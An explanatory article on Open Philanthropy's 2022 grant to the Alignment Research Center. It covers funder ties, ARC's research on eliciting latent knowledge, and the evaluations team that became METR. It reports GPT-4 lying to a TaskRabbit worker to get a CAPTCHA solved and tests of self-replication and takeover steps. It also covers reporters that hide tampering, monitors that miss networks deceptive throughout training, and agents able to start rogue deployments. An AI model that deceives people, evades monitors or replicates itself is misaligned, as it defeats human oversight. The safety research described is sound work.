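# Open Philanthropy's 2022 general support grant to the Alignment Research Center

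## What was the grant, and who gave it to whom?

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, recommended a grant of $265,000 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human interests. The grant was for general support, so ARC could spend it on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, lists the grant under that date in its public *Grants Database*.

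ARC works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system may learn something that looks right during training but goes wrong later, perhaps in work too complicated for people to check.

For the funder this was a small sum. The database has at least four other AI-risk grants for the same month, ranging from $444,000 for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German policy think tank, to $13.3 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ARC's grant makes up about 1.5 percent of the five together. (The $24 million that went to the similarly named Arc Institute that month has nothing to do with ARC. It was for scientific research and biosecurity.)

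### What "recommended" means

Open Philanthropy mostly gave away donors' money. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff choose causes, investigate possible grantees and recommend grants for the donors to fund. Good Ventures has no employees and relies largely on this work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page.

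Open Philanthropy typically sends its grant recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account at a public charity from which donors direct gifts. In other cases it sends them to Good Ventures, which appears to have paid ARC's grant directly. Granted's *Alignment Research Center* profile, which draws on private foundations' yearly tax returns, lists a 2022 payment of $265,000 from the Good Ventures Foundation for "general support."

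Moskovitz and Tuna both sit on the boards of Open Philanthropy's nonprofit and its associated company, and Moskovitz chairs the nonprofit's board. The donors therefore helped to govern the organisation that advised them on spending their money. In practice, a recommendation from Open Philanthropy was close to a decision, although the money was legally the foundation's to give.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In its press release, the organization linked the change to its growing role advising several major donors rather than mainly one, and said it had directed more than $4 billion in giving since 2014. It still works closely with Good Ventures.

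### ARC in early 2022

Paul Christiano founded ARC in April 2021. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 to work on more theoretical questions.

A year later, *ARC is hiring!*, a notice from early 2022, still listed only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC hoped to add one or two more in the following months. The notice described ARC's work as theoretical, aimed at finding alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked inside. As an introduction, ARC referred applicants to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, its report on how to get an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer.

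In the same notice, ARC offered full-time researchers between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, and interns $15,000 a month. The $265,000 grant would therefore have covered one full-time researcher's salary for about eight to twenty-one months, before payroll taxes and office costs. That was a significant sum for an organisation with two researchers, though not enough to double its size for long. Open Philanthropy never explained how it chose the amount.

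ARC's tax-exempt status was also new. According to Granted, the IRS issued the ruling in 2022. The status makes donations to ARC tax-deductible. It also makes grants simpler for a private foundation such as Good Ventures, which US law requires to supervise spending more closely when a grantee lacks charitable status.

### Three sentences

The whole public account of the grant is three sentences by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy stated the amount, the recipient and the form of support in one, and named the focus area in another. In the middle sentence, the only substantive one, it described ARC as developing alignment strategies that "can be adopted by industry today and scaled to future machine learning systems".

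The grant page and ARC's hiring notice both describe the aim of finding methods that survive scaling, but their emphasis differs. The grant page doesn't use the word "theoretical", and the hiring notice doesn't mention adoption by industry today. The two descriptions are compatible, since a theorist can look for methods that a company could use at once. But someone who read only the grant page could easily picture an engineering group, when ARC at that time consisted of two people who proposed algorithms and then tried to think of cases in which the algorithms would fail.

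The page gives no project, term, staff names, expected result or reason for the amount. It doesn't mention eliciting latent knowledge, although ARC's report on it was only about three months old. It also doesn't mention evaluations, the tests for dangerous abilities in AI models that a new team at ARC took up later in 2022. It is reasonable to infer that Open Philanthropy gave the money for work on eliciting latent knowledge, because the report was ARC's most prominent work at the time, but nothing on the page supports the same inference about evaluations.

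Open Philanthropy's grant pages were normally this brief. When it recommended $625,000 for FAR AI, another alignment nonprofit, in December 2022, it published the sum, a line about the organisation and the focus area. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* contains no argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy also wrote just three sentences when it recommended $5.3 million, exactly twenty times ARC's first grant, for Redwood Research, another alignment group. The page for ARC's second grant, $1.25 million in November 2022, was just as brief, though Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* gives a term of two years.

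The short page on ARC's grant is not evidence of whether Open Philanthropy's investigation was careless or thorough. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about the $30 million over three years that it recommended for OpenAI in March 2017, publishing the case for the grant, an explanation of its size, questions for a later review and an account of the discussions. It wrote about that grant "largely because of its size and unusual structure" (Open Philanthropy, 2017), and ARC's grant was neither large nor unusual.

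### What general support allows

Because the $265,000 was general support, it wasn't tied to a plan of work. ARC could spend it on salaries, rent, computing, legal fees or a reserve, and could drop one line of research and start another without asking anyone. Under a project grant, the grantee proposes a piece of work with a budget and a timetable, reports on that work, and usually needs the funder's consent to spend the money on anything else.

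General support suits a group like ARC rather well. Its researchers expected most of their proposals to fail, since finding counterexamples was half of their method, so a schedule of promised results would have meant little. A young organisation also has costs that don't belong to any project, such as hiring and accounting, and project budgets often cover these poorly.

A funder that gives general support gives up control over the direction of the work and most of its means of finding out what the money did. The grant goes into the same account as every other unrestricted donation, so nobody can match it with a particular paper or hire. Project grants can also be less precise than they look, because if an organisation would have done the work anyway, the grant frees its other money for something else. But a project grant at least leaves behind a stated plan, which an outsider can later compare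 with the result. Open Philanthropy published no such plan for ARC.

A funder can give general support and still be closely involved with the grantee. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was also general support, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that its case for the grant rested more on that partnership than on the money. Nothing on the ARC page suggests a similar arrangement. In the 2017 text, Open Philanthropy also said that it was often hesitant to provide too high a share of any one organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share of funding for other grantees in the field.

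A general support grant isn't tied to a particular project, so the funder mostly has to assess the organisation and its people. For ARC in early 2022, that mainly meant assessing Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy had known for years.

### The ties between funder and grantee

In May 2015, Open Philanthropy published *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), notes of a conversation with Christiano, who was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. It had consulted him as part of its investigation into the risks of AI. By March 2017, he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, according to the disclosures at the end of its OpenAI page.

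It is less certain whether Christiano still advised Open Philanthropy when ARC received its grant in March 2022. The EA Forum's undated profile, *Paul Christiano*, describes him as running ARC and advising Open Philanthropy at the same time, so he seems to have kept the advisory role after ARC was founded. He plausibly still held it in March 2022, but the profile doesn't confirm this.

The closest tie between Open Philanthropy and ARC was Ajeya Cotra. She joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra* biography, and became known for a long report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. In December 2021, while still employed there, she wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with Christiano and Xu. ARC recommended that document as the best way to understand its work.

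She was also Christiano's partner. On February 23, 2022, within weeks of the grant, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay on her forecasts that described her as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and Christiano as her fiancé. The passage is preserved in an index of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, under *Ajeya Cotra*. The two had married by June 2023, when *A Field Guide to AI Safety* (Kelsey Piper, 2023) called Christiano her husband, so they were probably still engaged in March 2022. Piper also placed Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, at ARC in mid-2023, more than a year after the grant.

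Cotra later led Open Philanthropy's programme on technical AI safety, which would naturally handle a grantee like ARC. She now works at METR, the independent nonprofit that ARC's evaluations team became, and her biography there dates the Open Philanthropy role to 2024. Neither *Ajeya Cotra* nor Alexander's essay suggests that she ran AI grantmaking in 2022.

Open Philanthropy disclosed none of these ties on the grant page, in line with its general policy. In August 2017 it had generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and its grantees, and it removed most of the older disclosures from its website, partly out of concern for their privacy. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still required investigators to disclose relevant relationships internally, and those who approved a grant had to consider them first. Open Philanthropy argued that its investigators know their fields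 well and so sometimes know the applicants, and that ruling out every such grant would mean missing some of its best opportunities. That is a fair point about a field as small as alignment was in 2022, but it leaves outsiders having to trust that the internal procedure worked.

A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's summary of its conflict-of-interest rules gives an idea of that procedure. It included an example very close to this case, a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Investigators had to list their family, romantic partners, close friends and other connections, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then chose a remedy. The mildest was to inform the others who had to approve the grant, a stricter one was to bring in an independent reviewer, and the strictest was for the investigator to withdraw from the case. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest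 Policy* retains these remedies but no longer includes the spouse example. The rules changed from time to time, so the version in force in March 2022 may have differed in detail.

Open Philanthropy did not say on the page who investigated or approved the ARC grant, or whether anyone recused themselves. Cotra held a research post at the time, but neither that nor her engagement to Christiano is evidence that she took part in the decision.

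## What was ARC's research on eliciting latent knowledge, and where did it lead?

When Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, ARC was working mostly on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). "Latent" knowledge here means information that a system uses in its calculations but that doesn't show in its output. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through nine possible solutions and found a way for each to fail.

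### The diamond in the vault

ARC's example is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecasts look good, and the developers train a model to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast gets a high score from that model.

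The score depends only on how the future looks on camera, so a plan that lets a thief hang a picture of the diamond in front of the lens scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a system that plans well enough could get around those too, and the owners would have to keep improving the cameras to keep up with it.

To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor still has to represent the thief's tampering with the camera in its calculations. If people could get at that information, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The developers would therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

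They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as footage of a weak AI system whose tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

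| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The theft behind the faked picture can't go into the training data, because nobody could label it correctly. The two reporters give the same answers on examples that people can label correctly, so they earn the same score and training doesn't favour the honest translator over the simulator. If some of the labels are wrong, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces people's mistakes.

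Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would simply learn to translate in training, but they said nobody had an argument to rule out the simulator.

### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, where the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. For simplicity, the report mostly assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The breaker wins only if the system gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though it understands the question and has the right answer inside it. This rule let ARC put off the question of what "knowing" means for a machine.

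The standard is strict because ARC feared that a method that worked on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. ARC also thought the game was fast, since two people can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

Better labels rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Suppose that a person operates the vault, hacks the camera in a way that a colleague watching the footage doesn't think of, and then labels the case herself. A reporter that imitates the colleague now gets the case wrong, while the translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful person, one who checks for every hack the operator might use. This reporter passes every training case but still misses a hack that relies on physics no human understands. Giving the people AI assistants only changes which person the reporter imitates.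 *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concluded that the developers would also have to penalise something about how the reporter works inside.

One such proposal relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out events roughly as they happen and produces the finished footage last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator needs the rest of the footage, because a clue such as a rip in the fake screen might appear later. The builder therefore adds a penalty that grows with how much of the predictor's calculation a reporter needs. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so training should favor the one with the smaller penalty, which seems to be the translator.

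The breaker then describes a careful thief, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens and will steal it only if nobody can ever find out. At the moment of rigging, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. This reporter needs less of the calculation than the translator does, so it incurs a smaller penalty, and it hides the theft.

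Setbacks like this didn't discourage ARC. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to propose strategies for ELK. Entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy that survived every counterexample on ARC's list would earn $5,000. A strategy that was new to ARC could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or if finding a counterexample to it was hard enough.

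ARC received 197 proposals before the contest closed in February. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and no one won the $50,000.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in an early round, suggested that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might put up the fake screen faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two camera frames. The translator would describe the last two attempts in nearly the same way. The simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty on jumps would catch it. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes what is stored but reverses the meaning, so an honest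 translator's answers would have to jump as well.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Many outsiders had looked for a solution, mostly along the same lines, and none had found one. That is useful evidence when a method depends on people running out of counterexamples.

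ARC did not name a funder for the $274,000 in prizes, either when it announced the contest or when it published the results. The total is close to the $265,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in March, and the dates nearly match, but these similarities are not evidence of where the money came from.

The contest results show another tie between the two organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, also entered, and ARC judged his proposals worth $15,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* explains that ARC couldn't pay him because he sat on its board. ARC published that notice before the February 15 deadline, so he held the seat only weeks before the grant.

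Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. One winner, Jacob Hilton, is now ARC's vice president of research.

### From reporters to estimates

After the contest, ARC largely stopped proposing penalties for reporters and asked what it would mean to explain a network's behaviour. Suppose ARC could explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in ordinary cases, namely that it represents a diamond in the room. If the predictor then made the same forecast for another reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the explanation would no longer fit, and a program could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would avoid the choice between translator and simulator, because people would no longer rely on the reporter's answers.

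A full proof of how a large network behaves is out of reach, so ARC looked for something weaker. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a mathematical quantity and an informal argument about it and returns a best guess. By default, it treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

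Prime numbers are an example. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about one time in 191. But they are either both odd or both even, and accounting for that doubles the estimate. Similar facts about division by 3, 5 and so on lower it to about one in 145. Each argument improves the estimate without proving it. ARC described making such reasoning precise as central to its approach to ELK.

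*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any error it predicted. The paper proposes two formal versions of this principle and shows that there are barriers to building an accurate estimator of this kind for two estimation problems.

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to learn how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. ARC wants to get the answer from the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, using no more computation than sampling would. Sampling is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10<sup>18</sup>,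 so sampling would need roughly 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator at least as accurate as sampling, given the network's weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In the time it would take to run the network on 1/ε² samples, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to perform well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

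The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it means the estimator can't assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. If a network with *n*-bit inputs outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, and a rough analysis otherwise suggests an average of 0, a sampler estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is practically zero, unless it finds a structural reason for a different estimate. This is useful for evaluating a system that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

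### The 2026 result

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the programme so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the units in the layer before. The task was to estimate the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs.

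Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer to the output. At each layer, it calculates quantities called cumulants: the average value of each unit, how the units vary together, and further corrections for departures from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth and width *n*, they proved that the algorithm can reach a small enough target error about *n* times faster than sampling by tracking more cumulants. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but the experiments used the standard kind.

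At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked the highest-order corrections tested. According to the theory, wider networks would restore the advantage.

The results on rare events are the most directly relevant to safety. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs would usually produce no such event.

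These results are for networks with random weights, which have no learned knowledge to elicit. The work is therefore still far from solving the diamond problem. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train a small network to copy a random one. The method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms.

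### Objections and replies

Many machine learning researchers doubted the theoretical approach from the start because it seemed to lack feedback from the real world. Christiano and colleagues shared some of that worry in 2021, but answered that a precise counterexample is also feedback, and that experiments on weak models might not reveal problems that only strong ones have. That is a fair reply, but counterexamples can only show that an idea fails. The 2025 goal answers the objection better, because researchers can test whether an algorithm beats sampling.

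A harder objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's workings could be hidden that well in its weights, analyzing the finished network would not help. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, accepts this and replies that ARC would watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself. Winer also concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

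David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, has published the most detailed criticism, and ARC referred its readers to it. *ARC's research agenda*, a post by an outside mathematician, summarises his case. The post is a weak source because LessWrong rejected it under a rule against text written with AI help. According to the post, Matolcsi gives the full plan almost no chance of success, while ARC's researchers usually estimate 10 to 20 percent.

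One of his arguments is that much of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" because of a fact about the world, and a program that looks for explanations could waste effort on millions of such facts. Winer responds to the general problem by treating the data and the network differently. Nobody designed the data to fool anyone, he argues, so ARC can learn about it from samples and be suspicious only of the network. The mathematician objects that AI systems now write a growing share of that data.

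Matolcsi's argument about anomaly detection is the most damaging for ELK, because anomaly detection was the part of the programme meant to catch the thief with the faked picture. If a network has been deceptive throughout training, deception is its normal reason for behaving well, so a detector that looks for abnormal reasons won't flag it. ARC has no worked-out reply. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

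### Christiano's return

Christiano left ARC in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He stayed partly involved in the research and is one of the two senior authors on the 2026 paper. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, while still working for the government one day a week.

He described ARC as a backup plan. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that ARC's approach is the most promising alternative if they do. The approach assumes that every computation, including a trained network, has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he considers less likely than not.

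Overall, he gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for networks trained on real-world data. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimated that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He also thought that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

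## What did ARC's evaluations team do, and how did it become METR?

In 2022 ARC also began more practical work, testing existing AI models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes came from OpenAI to start the team, which became known as ARC Evals. At OpenAI she had checked code models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, and had also worked on forecasting at DeepMind.

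### The team and the March grant

It isn't clear which month Barnes arrived. The first firm date is July 19, 2022, when she advertised for three to ten contractors in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*. She already had three or four contractors and interns, so the work had begun somewhat earlier. In September, she still called the team new in *Evaluations project @ ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev/engineer* (Barnes, 2022).

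Open Philanthropy recommended its grant in March, about four months before the July advertisement. ARC still had only its two theorists early that year, so the evaluations team was probably no more than a plan at that point. Open Philanthropy could have known of such a plan, since Karnofsky sat on ARC's board weeks before the grant and was advising Barnes on the project by September. But no public document, including the grant page, shows that anyone at Open Philanthropy had evaluations in mind.

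The grant was general support, so ARC could spend it on the new team. The early work was fairly cheap. Barnes offered contractors $50 an hour, so four people working her minimum of 20 hours a week would have cost about $104,000 over six months.

The contractors ran something like a text-based game in which a language model tried to earn money and copy itself, and a contractor described what happened after each move. The team's software had the model suggest several next actions, and a person or the model picked one. The contractors also looked for steps that a power-seeking AI would have to take but that current models couldn't, even with clever prompting. They then tried to disprove each finding by looking for a way around the step or a prompt that got a model to do it.

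Barnes wanted results that AI companies could base commitments on. For example, a company might promise not to train a larger model once its current one passed a certain level of ability, unless it had also met a standard for alignment. ARC's theorists worked on future systems, while Barnes's team tried to find out how close present systems were to being dangerous and what developers should do once they became dangerous.

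### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

The team became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI and ARC described the team's tests of early versions of GPT-4. ARC had also tested Anthropic's model, Claude. ARC wanted to know whether either model could gain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and become hard to shut down.

Barnes said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, that the danger threshold was "whether the model could plausibly autonomously replicate itself, assuming no human resistance". The team deliberately ignored the chance that somebody would notice the copies and switch them off. It also assumed that a model that could do the basic steps could repeat them on a larger scale.

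To choose tasks, the researchers imagined the easiest route to an AI takeover and picked out its hardest steps. One task was to use a credit card to set up a server running a copy of the model. They described the task and the available tools to the model, watched where it failed, then gave it better tools or instructions and tried again. Sometimes a researcher chose the best of several actions the model suggested, or corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact. They did this to see whether the model would still fail once the easily fixed problems were removed.

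ARC concluded that the versions it tested did not appear able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down. GPT-4 could supply a lot of information but used it badly. When asked to run a phishing campaign, it could list the necessary steps in some detail, but it would send the email before building the website the email linked to.

The main limitation was that ARC couldn't fine-tune the models, meaning train them further on examples of the tasks. This matters because developers train models to refuse certain requests or to say they can't do things, whether or not they can. The researchers fixed by hand the failures they thought fine-tuning would remove, but this was partly guesswork. Barnes also expected others to find cleverer ways of using the models later.

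The team had forecast how many abilities the public would find in GPT-4 that the tests had missed, and the actual number was at the low end of its forecast, Barnes said in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). She added that she still had no systematic way to rule out some untried trick. Later measurements also fit ARC's conclusion. METR estimates that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four minutes, and keeping a copy of GPT-4 running on paid servers would surely take a person much longer.

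### The CAPTCHA episode

GPT-4 had no good way of using the internet in these tests. It wrote commands such as "Browser, click on this", and a person on the team carried them out. The model was therefore far less independent than it sounds in the story people often remember, in which it went onto the internet, hired a worker and tricked that person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

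The worker, hired through the odd-job site TaskRabbit, asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal what it was, so it made up a lie and told the worker it had a vision impairment. But this was a supervised test in which a person did the browsing, and ARC still found that the model couldn't carry out the larger plan.

Barnes didn't think having a person do the browsing changed the conclusions much, because she expected software to do it soon. By June 2023, plug-ins already gave GPT-4 access to the web.

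### The split from ARC

On September 19, 2023, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become a separate organisation. It took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on December 4. The only reason METR's *Updates* gives for the separation is that the team was finishing its "incubation period" at ARC.

Barnes reported to Christiano, but in September 2022 she described her project as mostly siloed from ARC's other work. By mid-2023 the evaluations team was attracting its own donors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $1,401,000 specifically for ARC Evals. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* reported that the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy had recommended another $220,000. It also estimated that the team could use millions of dollars more over the next 18 months. Separating a growing testing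 organisation from a small theory group would have been natural, though neither ARC nor METR seems to have given this as a reason.

METR is a nonprofit with its own tax return. Barnes founded it and is its chief executive, although in April 2024 she temporarily became head of research. Christiano sat on its board and served as a technical adviser, but he is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's profile of him. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose models the project tested first.

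The staff seem to have moved from ARC to METR gradually. METR's tax return for 2024, available through ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists eleven paid people, six of whom also received money from a related organisation, presumably ARC. Barnes got about 30 percent of her pay for the year from that organisation. If her salary was steady, she would have changed employers around April.

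ARC also gave METR $4,553,935 in 2024, according to ARC's return for that year. METR reported revenue of $13,639,155 and spending of $8,234,524 for the same year. The revenue almost certainly includes ARC's transfer, because METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5,404,631, exactly its revenue minus its spending. METR must therefore have started the year with no net assets, and anything it received from ARC during the year would have to be in the revenue.

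If so, ARC provided about a third of the contributions METR received in 2024, and other donors gave about $9 million. Without the transfer, METR would have finished the year with about $850,000.

### Who funds METR

METR says it has never taken money from AI companies. The companies do give it access to their models and a large amount of free use, which it needs for evaluations and other research. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models, and the rest comes from donations.

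METR calls the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, its first large institutional backer. The award gave METR about $17 million for its part in a joint project with the research institute RAND. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's plan to test AI systems as autonomous agents while RAND concentrated on how people might misuse them. METR's other funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024.

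METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its funders. The list ends with "many others", so a direct grant is possible, though it would be odd to leave out a large one. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may still have reached METR through ARC. Both of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants to ARC were for general support, and ARC could have passed on whatever remained.

METR used to accept gifts from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to an earlier fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. It now refuses any donation made by AI company employees or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

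### METR in 2026

METR now does much of its work inside the companies it assesses. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, METR concluded that AI agents in use at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Its staff have also spent weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

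In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, and it gave a wide margin of uncertainty for its broader estimate. The published version was heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

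That dependence on the companies is central to a dispute about METR's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small for the job, had too many social ties to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues more broadly that many evaluation groups share board members and advisers, and that they grew with funding from effective altruism, the movement to which many early funders of AI safety belonged.

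METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it reports any conflicts it can't remove. Barnes gives a partial defence in her fundraising appeal, where she says that judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who know the latest research, and that those people might otherwise work for the companies. METR does publish unwelcome findings, such as the weaknesses in the monitoring systems. But this doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, since METR still relies on each company to give it access.

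### Time horizons and their limits

METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon". Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is expected to succeed at 50 percent of the time.

METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 percent horizon of about four minutes. The horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is probably at least 16 hours. That is nearly eight doublings in 37 months, or one every four to five months. The horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be, and Mythos Preview's falls to about three hours if it must succeed 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and 18 minutes.

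METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It had acknowledged in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and it was already building longer ones.

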